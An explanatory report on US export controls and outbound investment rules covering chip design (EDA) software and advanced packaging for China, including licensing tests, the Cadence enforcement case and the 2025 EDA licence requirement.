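# US Export and Investment Controls on Chip Design Software and Advanced Packaging

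## How a chip is designed, made and packaged, and which US rules reach each step

The United States restricts China's access to chip design software and advanced packaging, as well as to finished chips and lithography machines. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design a chip, check it and prepare it for manufacture. Advanced packaging is a set of techniques for joining several pieces of silicon into one device. Every modern chip depends on EDA software, and the processors that train large AI models also depend on advanced packaging.

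Two departments run the restrictions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology. The Treasury Department controls American investment, meaning money and the know-how that tends to come with it. Their rules use different legal tests, and a Chinese company can fall under one set, both or neither. The measures specific to EDA software and advanced packaging began in August 2022, and both departments were still revising their rules in late 2026.

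### From specification to finished processor

A processor for training AI models, such as those that Nvidia sells and that Huawei designs for the Chinese market, begins at a design house, a company that designs chips and usually owns no factory. Engineers first write a specification that sets how many calculations the chip should perform each second, how much power it may draw, and how quickly it must exchange data with memory and other processors. They then describe the circuit's behaviour in a specialised programming language. EDA programs translate that description into a network of logic gates, choose a position for each gate and lay out the wires between them. Engineers run other programs at every stage to check for errors. The result is a very large file of geometric shapes, with one set for each layer of the chip. The design house sends this file to the manufacturer, a step called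 "tape-out". An error found after tape-out can delay the chip by months and require millions of dollars in new tooling.

The manufacturer is usually a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. The foundry needs a set of photomasks, which are the stencils for each layer, and a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines deposit thin films on the wafer, a lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto it, and other machines etch material away or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. This cycle repeats for dozens of layers, and the whole process takes around three months. A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, but only about sixty for the largest AI processors. US rules call the company that does this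 work the front-end fabricator. The steps after fabrication are known as the "back end".

A process node is a named generation of manufacturing process, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number once matched a physical dimension of the transistor but is now a label, and one company's 7 nm may differ from another's. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each uses less power, partly because the transistor's shape has changed. Flat designs gave way to the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin, and at the most advanced nodes the FinFET is giving way to the gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), whose gate surrounds the channel. Each foundry supplies a design kit, a set of files with the layout rules and electrical models of its process. EDA programs work from that kit, so a design house that switches foundries has to redo much of the physical layout.

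Once the wafer is complete, a tester probes each circuit and records the bad ones, and a saw cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies. An ordinary chip then needs little more than a small circuit board beneath it and a protective case. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so its makers place it beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked memory dies and comes from a different manufacturer, typically SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The processor and memory sit together on an interposer, a connecting layer that is often a piece of silicon. Placing dies side by side in this way is called 2.5D assembly, and stacking them is called 3D assembly.

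Foundries traditionally sent finished wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States or JCET in China. That division is less clear in advanced packaging, because making an interposer resembles making a wafer, and TSMC does much of this work for AI processors itself. After packaging, the finished device goes through a last round of tests at full speed and temperature. A fault that appears only at this stage is expensive because it can waste good memory along with the bad die.

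Chip production usually crosses several borders. A design house in Shenzhen may use American software, send its design file to Taiwan, have Korean memory mounted next to its die and take delivery of the finished chip in China. Software licences, design files, wafers and memory travel separately, and export law can apply to each.

### How export controls work

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Nearly all items of US origin are "subject to the EAR", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). This means only that BIS may regulate them, and most are exported without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it.

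An item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is a five-character code. BIS's *Classify your item* breaks it down into a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the specific entry. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI processors, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 3D991, which covers much ordinary EDA software, the D stands for software. An item that fits no entry is "EAR99" and usually needs no licence, unless it is for a prohibited destination, user or use.

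Each ECCN has reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the destination to see whether a licence requirement applies. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "China" here includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip rules generally name Macau in addition to Group D:5.

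An exporter can ship an item that requires a licence if BIS approves the application. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review it. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and disputes between departments should be resolved within 90 days of the application unless one is escalated to the President. An applicant who is denied a licence can appeal, for instance by showing that buyers can readily get a comparable product from a non-US source. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS attaches to a rule. For many chip items bound for China the policy is a "presumption of denial", although BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still approve applications case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

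An export can also take place within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law "deems" this an export to China, and the company needs whatever licence it would need to send the material there. BIS reviewed 1,320 such licences in 2019, about 44% of which concerned Chinese nationals.

An end-use rule requires a licence because of what the recipient will do with an item, even where the ECCN and the destination alone would not. It generally applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of that use, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. The newest example took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced AI processors to a data centre if they know that it will provide computing power above a threshold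 to firms headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. In its announcement, BIS (2026) called the rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the departments' roles are less clearly divided than the statutes suggest.

The Entity List restricts exports to particular foreign companies and people, including Huawei and SMIC, whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send listed parties controlled items, and often uncontrolled ones as well. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list. The Biden administration added many more names and also built up controls on whole technologies and countries.

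Controls on American goods alone would miss most advanced chips, which are made in Taiwan and South Korea. BIS addresses this with its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. An item made abroad becomes subject to the EAR if it is the immediate product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. The rule has several versions for different targets, each combining a condition about the product with one about its destination, its use or the parties to the sale.

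The Entity List version of the foreign direct product rule includes 3D991 among its software entries, so a chip can fall under the rule because of the software used to design it. Essential equipment includes testing equipment, and the rule covers both finished and unfinished wafers. If Huawei orders a chip from a Taiwanese foundry whose etching machines derive from US technology, the wafer is subject to the EAR. The foundry then needs a US licence to deliver it, because Huawei's entry on the list has the "footnote 1" designation that triggers this version. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 with Huawei in mind. Another version, for AI processors and the computers that contain them, now applies regardless of destination.

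Several provisions of the EAR also allow BIS to notify an individual exporter that certain sales now need a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use or diversion. Lawyers call the notice an "is-informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. It binds only the recipient and can take effect at once. BIS does not have to publish it, so outsiders often learn of one from the company that received it. Nvidia disclosed a licence requirement on its H20 processor in a securities filing in April 2025, and the EDA company Synopsys announced in a press release that May that it had received a letter about its sales to China. BIS withdrew the requirement on EDA firms in July.

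### The October 2022 controls and their successors

The rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022 combined most of these tools, and nearly every later chip control builds on it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCNs for advanced AI chips and for computers containing them. The new chip entry covered chips that combined high computing power with links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule also imposed end-use controls on supercomputers in China and on Chinese factories that made chips at advanced nodes. Advanced nodes were defined as 16 or 14 nm and below, or any transistor that was not flat, for logic chips; 18 nm and below for working memory (DRAM); and 128 layers or more for flash memory. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* separately lists the rule's restriction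 on people, which required Americans to get a licence to support such factories even when no American product was involved.

The rule did not single out packaging. BIS had issued a separate control two months earlier on electronic design automation (EDA) software for chips with gate-all-around transistors.

BIS then revised the controls roughly once a year. Nvidia made versions of its processors for China with the links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover them. Those changes also confirmed that test equipment stayed outside the controls unless it raised a chip to a restricted node. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and equipment for advanced packaging. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) counted three software tools added at the same time. Since January 2025 foundries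 and OSATs have also had to presume that advanced logic chips from designers without BIS approval are controlled AI processors. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

### How investment rules work

An American venture fund that buys a stake in a Shanghai EDA start-up exports nothing, so BIS's licensing system does not ordinarily apply. The purchase is instead covered by the Treasury's outbound investment programme, which stems from an executive order of August 2023. The programme took effect on 2 January 2025 under the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*. The Treasury reasons there that American investment often brings more than money, including "intangible benefits" such as managerial help, prestige, and introductions to skilled staff and further investors. The order names one country of concern, China,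 including Hong Kong and Macau.

The legal test is based on what the foreign company does. An investment in a company that carries on one of the listed activities is either prohibited or notifiable, meaning the investor must report it. In semiconductors, the bans cover investment in developers of EDA software, makers of certain fabrication and packaging tools, and companies that design, fabricate or package advanced chips. Investment in companies that design, fabricate or package other chips is notifiable. These rules can apply even if the company's product contains nothing American and never leaves China.

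BIS decides on licences before a shipment leaves, whereas the Treasury does not license individual deals, although it can exempt one in the national interest. Investors must investigate the target themselves, determine which class the deal falls into, and report a notifiable deal within 30 days after completing it. According to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), investors filed about 100 reports in the programme's first 21 months, for semiconductors and AI together.

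That document proposes new rules. Congress gave the programme its own statute, the COINS Act, in December 2025, and the Treasury is taking comments on the replacement regulations until 7 December 2026. The new regulations are due by 13 March 2027, and the existing ones remain in force until then, according to the law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

The investment rules covered EDA software and advanced packaging from their first day. BIS added the two piece by piece.

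| Step | Who does it | Export controls (BIS) | Investment rules (Treasury, since January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design house, using EDA software | EDA software for gate-all-around chips, August 2022; three software tools, December 2024; letters to EDA firms, May to July 2025 | EDA developers and designers of advanced chips: banned. Designers of other chips: notifiable |
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Equipment and advanced-node factories, October 2022; revised October 2023 and December 2024 | Advanced chips and certain tools: banned. Other chips: notifiable |
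| Packaging with memory | Foundry or OSAT; memory from a separate maker | High-bandwidth memory and packaging equipment, December 2024; presumption for foundries and OSATs, January 2025, tightened November 2026 | Advanced packaging and tools for it: banned. Other packaging: notifiable |
| Final test | OSAT or foundry | Test equipment largely outside the advanced-node controls, confirmed October 2023 | Testing alone is not a listed activity |

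## What design software does and why Chinese chip firms depend on it

A leading processor contains at least tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw or check by hand, so engineers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software at almost every stage of a design. Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, an American business that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. Chinese chip designers, like those elsewhere, rely on these three suppliers.

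### From description to layout file

A large AI processor contains many thousands of copies of a small circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. To design this circuit, an engineer starts from the specification and describes the circuit in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL. The text looks like a computer program, but the components it describes all work at the same time. It defines what each register (a small store for one number) should hold after every tick of the chip's clock, without describing any transistors.

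Engineers can still write a chip design without EDA software, because they need little more than a text editor. But they may lose access to ready-made circuit blocks, which EDA companies license as "IP". Cadence's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists blocks that connect a chip to high-bandwidth memory and to the rest of a server. A design house without them has to develop its own.

A simulator takes the description and a set of test inputs, and calculates how every signal would change over time. Engineers compare the output with the specification. They cannot test every input, because two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. They therefore also use formal verification programs, which prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. For the largest tests, engineers use emulators, which are cabinets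 of special hardware configured to behave like the chip. Without such hardware, these tests could take weeks or months, according to Cadence. A team with poor verification tools can still finish a design, but it will miss more mistakes before the first chips come back from the foundry. An old simulator is still largely useful, because the logic of a multiplier is the same at 28 nm as at 3 nm.

Logic synthesis turns the description into gates. The program needs a target clock speed and a library of standard cells, which are small ready-drawn circuits for one foundry process, each with figures for its size, delay and power use. The output is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. Many netlists can perform the same function. To add two numbers, for example, a simple circuit passes the carry from each digit to the next and takes up little room, while a larger one works out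 the carries in parallel and finishes sooner. The program makes such choices throughout the chip, using estimates of how long each signal will take. An outdated program estimates these delays badly for a new process, so the chip comes out larger, slower or hotter than it should. Without a synthesis program, engineers would have to choose gates by hand, as they did until the 1980s.

Placement and routing programs turn the netlist into a physical layout by positioning the cells, distributing the clock signal and running the wires through a dozen or more layers of metal. At this stage the software must closely match the manufacturing process. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are too close together for an older lithography machine to print in one exposure, so the foundry divides the layer between two or more masks. The routing program must put neighbouring wires on different masks. SMIC relies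 heavily on this technique because it cannot buy the newest lithography machines. A routing program that predates the technique would produce a layout that SMIC could not manufacture.

Timing analysis checks whether every signal arrives when it should. The inputs are the netlist, the layout and the electrical resistance and capacitance of each wire, which another program extracts from the layout. At 2 gigahertz the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A signal that leaves one register has to reach the next in time for the following tick:

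register delay + delay of logic and wires + set-up time of the next register ≤ clock period

If the three terms on the left are 40, 430 and 20 picoseconds, they add up to 490 and leave 10 to spare. A 3% error in the middle term would use up that margin. The program repeats the sum for millions of paths, at several temperatures and voltages, and lists the ones that fail. A chip with slow paths may still work at a lower clock speed. A signal that arrives too early is a worse problem, because it can overwrite a value the next register is still storing, and slowing the clock does not fix that.

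Power analysis combines the layout with a record of how often each signal switches. Switching power is roughly αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuit that switches on each tick, C its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of switching power. The analysis maps power use and shows where the voltage sags. Engineers who work from outdated figures may give the busiest parts of the chip too few supply wires, and the logic there slows down or fails.

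Physical verification consists of two main checks on the finished layout. Design rule checking compares every shape with the foundry's rules on width, spacing and density. An advanced process has thousands of these rules. Layout-versus-schematic checking derives the circuit that the shapes would form and compares it with the netlist. Both checks produce a list of errors to fix. One misplaced shape among billions could short-circuit the chip, and a foundry would normally refuse a design that had not undergone both checks.

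The design house then writes the layout to a GDSII file, a format from the 1970s, or to its more compact successor, OASIS. Many programs, including free ones, can write these files. The software that calculates whether the shapes will work is much harder to replace. Design houses depend most on particular suppliers in the later steps, where these calculations use data from a specific foundry.

### Design kits and sign-off

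A foundry's process design kit contains the electrical models and layout rules that engineers need to design chips for its manufacturing process. The foundry bases the models on measurements of test chips. It writes the layout rules as scripts for a particular checking program, so it has to prepare and test a separate set for each program it supports. EDA companies help prepare the kits while a process is still in development. The foundry revises the kit as the process matures, and a new release may require features found only in recent versions of the tools.

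"Sign-off" is the last full round of timing, power and layout checks before tape-out. A foundry certifies particular tools for it, often down to the version, after comparing their results with measurements from manufactured chips or with the results of a tool it already trusts. If a design passes in a certified tool, the foundry and the design house have good reason to expect working chips. A design house that uses an uncertified tool bears the risk of a failed tape-out itself.

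Certification makes it hard for a new EDA company to enter the market. Besides good software, the company needs a foundry's confidential process data and time from its engineers, and foundries have most reason to spend that time on tools their customers already use. Cadence warns that its own products would become less desirable if it lost access to foundries' processes.

The big EDA companies also sell software to foundries. Process engineers use technology computer-aided design (TCAD) to develop the transistor before there is a process design kit. They enter a sequence of manufacturing steps, such as implanting atoms and heating the wafer, and the program calculates the resulting structure and how current will flow through it, so they need many fewer experimental wafers. Foundries use computational lithography after tape-out. Light blurs at this scale, so a square corner prints round and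 a thin line comes out short. The software distorts the layout's shapes on the mask to compensate.

SMIC needs both TCAD and computational lithography, but a design house needs neither. Restricting these two tools makes it harder for China to develop new processes, while restricting design tools affects what Chinese companies can make on existing processes, including those of foreign foundries.

### Who sells the tools

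Synopsys had 32% of the world EDA market in 2024, Cadence 29% and Siemens EDA 13%, a total of 74%, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Synopsys has since paid $35 billion for Ansys, then the fourth-largest EDA company, so the three firms' combined share is probably higher now. In China they had more than 70% of the market in July 2025, according to *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex.

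Market share probably understates how much companies that design advanced chips depend on American software. They need an adequate tool for every design step, so customers of a Chinese supplier that covers most steps still rely on an American supplier for the rest. Changing suppliers is also slow because engineers have years of scripts and habits built around one set of tools. Cadence reports that even an ordinary sale can take six months or longer. It names six Chinese competitors, including Huada Empyrean and X-Epic.

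### How a cut-off works

A design house usually installs EDA programs on its own computers and rents the right to use them. Cadence licenses most of its software for two to three years, with updates included. The customer receives a licence key, a protected file that lists which programs it may run, how many copies it may run at once and when the key expires. Each program checks the key when it starts, typically through a server on the customer's own network. The supplier therefore cannot normally switch the software off from abroad, and an export ban takes effect in stages.

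When export controls restrict EDA software, support and downloads stop first. Synopsys suspended its services in China when BIS required licences for EDA sales there for about six weeks in 2025. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-June the company had reopened its support site, SolvNet, but was still restricting some documents about EDA software. It had also resumed selling some hardware and IP, but not its main design tools, and could not take on new customers. Siemens restored full access to its software, along with sales and support, only after BIS withdrew the requirement, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025).

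A supplier can also close cloud accounts immediately. Cadence hosts design programs and emulators that customers use remotely, and a Chinese company that relies on them has no installed copy to use if its account is closed.

It is less clear how long installed programs would keep working under a ban. Synopsys's contracts typically run two to three and a half years, but the company issues a new key each year, according to the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, as relayed by TrendForce. Since December 2024, BIS has controlled keys that unlock or renew software in the same way as the software itself, so a supplier under a ban could not lawfully send the next key without a licence. Customers would have between a few days and almost a year left, depending on when their current key expired. Mydrivers nonetheless concluded that they could use the tools until their contracts ended, and even afterwards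 if they did their own maintenance, which seems inconsistent with annual keys. Perpetual licences keep working, but they cover only a small portion of Cadence's software and do not include new technology. Customers can also keep using IP they have already downloaded.

Some companies would turn to pirated copies with a disabled key check or a forged key. Cadence says that customers on the Entity List owe it money from anti-piracy cases, so at least some restricted companies have apparently used its software without paying. Passing licensed copies around is also illegal. BIS penalised Cadence in 2025 partly for agreeing to transfer tools from one Chinese customer to another, the processor designer Phytium.

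A pirated or perpetual copy does not expire, but it becomes less useful as manufacturing changes. For an established process such as 28 nm, whose design kit rarely changes, an old version could serve for many years. For a process still in development, it might fall behind within a year or two, when the foundry issues a kit that needs newer features. A Chinese foundry can delay this by keeping its kits compatible with the versions its customers still have, whereas TSMC has little reason to do so. Huawei lost its American suppliers' support after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019, but it still launched a 7 nm phone processor in 2023. It evidently relied on old copies, its own tools or both during those four years.

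Even a short ban can change what customers buy, because a company starting a design now has to consider whether it will still have working tools at sign-off. Synopsys said the effect of the six-week restriction in 2025 had outlasted the restriction itself, according to TrendForce.

### Designs with several dies

Reuters' *Synopsys rolls out new software tools for designing AI chips* (2026) noted that the flagship products of Nvidia and AMD now combine several dies. Engineers have to check these dies together. In a stack, each die heats its neighbours, which changes the speed of their circuits. The materials also expand by different amounts, which can bend the package and break connections. Signals that cross between dies need their own timing analysis, and the two dies may come from different foundries with different design kits.

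EDA companies sell separate tools for this work. Engineers use Cadence's Integrity 3D-IC to plan, lay out and analyse whole 2.5D and 3D assemblies, and other Cadence programs to calculate heat and electromagnetic interference. In March 2026 Synopsys (2026) announced its first chip design tools with Ansys's physics calculations built in. Samsung's foundry business now has certified sign-off checks for 3D designs in Synopsys's 3DIC Compiler, Brown reported for the engineering site Electronics360.

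These tools matter to Chinese companies that hope to make up for older manufacturing processes by joining more dies together. This approach reduces their need for the most advanced foundries but adds a design problem, and the leading tools for solving it come from the same American suppliers.

### AI in design software

EDA companies first used AI to search for better layouts and later added chat assistants. Synopsys now has AI programs for most stages of the design flow, including DSO.ai for placement and routing, according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2023 it introduced its Copilot, a chat assistant that used OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's cloud (Synopsys, 2023).

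More recent systems operate the design tools themselves. Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration* describes an agent, built by Synopsys and Nvidia, that breaks a verification goal into tasks, runs the tests and traces the causes of failures. Cadence says technology it acquired in 2025 shortens verification cycles from weeks to days. The suppliers also promote such products in China. At the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, a Siemens EDA executive argued that traditional design software was no longer sufficient, according to Chen's *Siemens EDA pushes agentic AI to cut chip design cycles in half*.

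On 30 September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model they are developing specifically to use Synopsys's tools. An engineer will set a goal, such as lower power use, and agents will run the tools, interpret the results and change the design until it passes the checks and is ready for the engineer to review. The model will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, and customers will get the computing power, the model and the tool licences as one service, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. A supplier could withdraw such a service immediately, whereas software with an installed licence key can keep running for months. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so design houses there are likely to lack access to GPT-Synopsys even without a new export rule.

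Synopsys is looking for another way to serve them. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia that the company was beginning to explore partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for the Chinese market. *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 9 October, summarised the interview. Subramanian said that designing a chip, from start to finish, now has to take less than a year.

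A partnership of this kind would help Chinese engineers use American tools faster, but they would still need the tools. The AI model proposes a change, and a timing or layout program calculates whether it works. Agents may need more licences than people because they can run the programs around the clock. AI can help Chinese companies write competing programs more quickly, and IT之家 notes a widespread view that it could eventually replace EDA software. But these companies would still need process data from the foundries and certification for sign-off.

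## Export controls on design software

Chinese companies can buy most EDA software without an American licence. BIS restricts certain kinds of program, certain uses and certain customers. It added these restrictions at different times, and more than one can apply to the same sale. For about six weeks in 2025, it required the main suppliers to get a licence for almost any EDA sale to China.

| Control | Software covered | When a sale to China needs a licence | In force |
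|---|---|---|---|
| General class (3D991) | Most ordinary EDA software | Only when another rule applies, such as the ones below | Before 2022 |
| Gate-all-around chips (3D006) | Programs specially designed for chips with this transistor | Any customer | October 2022 |
| Packaging design (3D992) | Programs for combining several dies in one device | Any customer | December 2024 |
| Advanced-node end use | All EDA software, and the process-modelling software called TCAD | The supplier knows the customer will design an advanced-node chip for production in China | December 2024 |
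| Multipatterning and lithography (3D993) | Programs that help older lithography machines print finer patterns | Customers that BIS links to advanced chip production | December 2024 |
| Entity List | Usually all of it | Customers that BIS has named | Varies by customer |

### The general class

ECCN 3D991 covers software "specially designed" to develop, produce or use general-purpose electronics, including ordinary processors and memory chips. Another entry, 3E991, covers the related technology, which in export law means technical knowledge such as manuals and engineering data. BIS controls both only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence for North Korea and a few other destinations, but not for China.

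The classification still matters for Chinese customers, partly because of the foreign direct product rule. Since 2020 suppliers have also needed a licence to sell 3D991 software to a Chinese "military end user", a term that covers the armed forces and companies whose work supports them. In 2025 BIS used this military rule to restrict sales to the whole country.

### Software for gate-all-around chips

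The first control written specifically for EDA software came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and enforce them through their own laws. In December 2021 the members added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. BIS brought this into US law with *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Section 1758 is the part of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The rule also covered two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond, and a combustion technique for gas turbines. BIS published these four controls before the meeting's other decisions because it considered them urgent.

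BIS published the rule on 15 August 2022, but the software entry, 3D006, did not take effect until 14 October. BIS's technical advisory committees had recommended letting industry comment on how the control should work.

A program falls under 3D006 if it meets two conditions. It must be specially designed for developing integrated circuits with any gate-all-around structure, which includes the nanosheet and nanowire designs that foundries use or are developing. It must also be specially designed either to turn a "register transfer level" description, the kind engineers write in Verilog, into a GDSII layout file or to optimise power or timing. The first of these tasks includes synthesis, placement and routing. A basic logic simulator does neither task, so it probably falls outside the entry.

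BIS gave technical and military reasons. It called gate-all-around designs key to nodes of 3 nm and below, and said their lower stray capacitance made chips 50% faster than those with conventional "bulk" designs. It said faster, more efficient and radiation-hardened chips would help defence and communication satellites, among other uses. BIS also noted that military and aerospace companies already used EDA software to design complex circuits.

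In 2022 the control had little effect on Chinese factories, because none of them was making gate-all-around chips. Samsung had begun only that summer, and TSMC did not start volume production until late 2025. The most exposed companies were Chinese design houses that wanted to use Samsung's and TSMC's newest processes. Exporters need a licence to send 3D006 software to China but not to most American allies, so competitors in Japan or Germany could keep buying the tools.

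### The December 2024 additions

Chinese companies could still use American tools to design FinFET chips for SMIC. BIS addressed this in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Suppliers now need a licence to provide EDA or TCAD software if they know the customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The threshold for logic chips is still 16 or 14 nm. BIS presented the requirement as a clarification, which implies it thought such sales already needed a licence.

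Whether an EDA supplier needs a licence under this rule depends on where the chip will be made. For example, a design house in Shanghai may be planning a 7 nm processor. If the supplier knows that SMIC will make the chip, it needs a licence for every tool it provides for the project, including a simulator classified under 3D991 that would otherwise not need one. If TSMC will make the same chip in Taiwan, this rule does not apply, although other rules may restrict the finished processor.

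The same document created new list entries for particular programs. Entry 3D992 includes EDA software for integrating several dies into one device, provided that it offers floor planning (deciding where each die goes) and can either design or simulate the dies and package together. A supplier needs a licence to sell it to anyone in China. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the target as software that supports complex 3D floorplans and runs advanced simulations of signal loss and electromagnetic interference. The entry requires neither, so a fairly simple program for arranging two dies side by side could qualify.

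Entry 3D993 covers software that helps a foundry print finer patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. It includes EDA software "designed or modified" for chips that use multipatterning (several masks for one layer). It also includes computational lithography software for DUV masks. BIS explained that such software could bring the smallest printable feature below 40 nm and help with the complicated task of dividing a layer between masks. Another paragraph covers software that raises the output of certain DUV machines by more than 1%.

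Only some sales of these programs to Chinese customers require a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, entry 3D993 combines the usual anti-terrorism controls with a licence requirement for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS gives that mark to companies it connects with China's efforts to produce advanced chips. The entry therefore doesn't require a licence to sell a multipatterning tool to an unlisted design house, but the end-use rule does if the supplier knows that the customer is designing a 7 nm chip for SMIC.

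The December 2024 rule also put licence keys under the same controls as their software. If BIS lists a customer after a sale, the supplier needs permission to send the next key, even though the customer already has the program installed. Unless BIS excludes the key, an export licence for the software also covers its key until the licence expires, but not upgrades.

### Why the tests are hard to apply

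Suppliers usually do not make separate software for each type of transistor, although a control on software for one type is based on the assumption that they do. The same routing program produces a FinFET or gate-all-around layout, depending on the design kit. The newer gate-all-around process may need some additional features, but most of the code is the same.

When BIS issued 3D006, it acknowledged that EDA software is distinguished by its capabilities, not by the type of circuit, and that the "specially designed" requirement could be "difficult to ascertain" in specific programs. It asked companies which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around design. It suggested features for routing, clock distribution, heat and signal quality, among others, all of which engineers also need for other chips.

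The general definition of "specially designed" in the EAR adds to the uncertainty. It covers software whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, but exempts some software that its maker developed for general use. A supplier that built one router for both FinFET and gate-all-around chips can argue that the exemption applies. BIS may answer that it meant to control the features added for the newer transistor. The wording in the 2024 entries, "designed" or "designed or modified", avoids this argument. It also covers a wider range of ordinary software, since a modern router for advanced chips has to support multipatterning.

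BIS controls a program that meets the 3D006 test whether or not the exporter includes a design kit. A supplier could lock the gate-all-around features and sell the rest, but it would then have to show that the remaining program no longer meets the test. Keys that unlock dormant features fall under older BIS policies, which vary by product category and which the 2024 clarification did not change.

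The end-use rule raises a different difficulty because one software licence can serve many projects. A design house might use the same tools for a 28 nm display chip at SMIC, a 7 nm processor at TSMC and another at SMIC. Only the last project triggers the rule, and the supplier may not know about it when signing a two- or three-year contract. The design house may not have chosen a foundry yet. Commercial interests and American law also give it reasons to keep its plans secret.

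Suppliers learn some of their customers' manufacturing plans through technical support. An engineer who helps a customer with SMIC's 7 nm design kit has a good idea of which foundry the customer plans to use. That can count as knowledge under export law, so the supplier cannot safely ignore it. The rule probably works better against large customers who need a lot of help than against small ones who install the tools and rarely call.

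### Named customers and the Cadence case

Most of these questions do not arise under the Entity List. A supplier needs a licence to provide Huawei and many other listed companies with anything subject to the EAR, so it does not have to determine which transistor or foundry the customer will use, but it does have to know who the customer is. Cadence's sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) show how that can fail.

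BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015. The university had used American components to build supercomputers that BIS said were believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling EDA hardware, software and chip design technology to the university under the customer name Central South CAD Center, an alias. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence also transferred technology without the necessary licence to Phytium, which had close links to the university.

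On 28 July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Prosecutors dated the conspiracy from February 2015 to April 2021, although Cadence had stopped doing business with both customers in 2020. The criminal penalties totaled nearly $118 million, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95 million. Because the Justice Department and BIS each credited payments made to the other, Cadence owed about $140 million overall, or roughly 3% of its 2024 revenue. The Justice Department said that employees in China had concealed the customer's identity from other Cadence staff, including compliance staff.

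The case shows that American EDA tools reached a Chinese military institution despite a ban that named it. It is weaker evidence for controlling more kinds of software, because the sales already needed a licence and the failure was in compliance and enforcement. BIS addressed a related problem in December 2024 by adding two warning signs to its guidance. Suppliers should investigate a new customer if its managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company, or if it asks for a product designed for a customer now on the list.

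### The cut-off from May to July 2025

On 12 May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs for 90 days. American officials soon complained that China was still holding back rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China had required export licences for seven of them since April. On 23 May, BIS told EDA suppliers they needed licences for sales to China.

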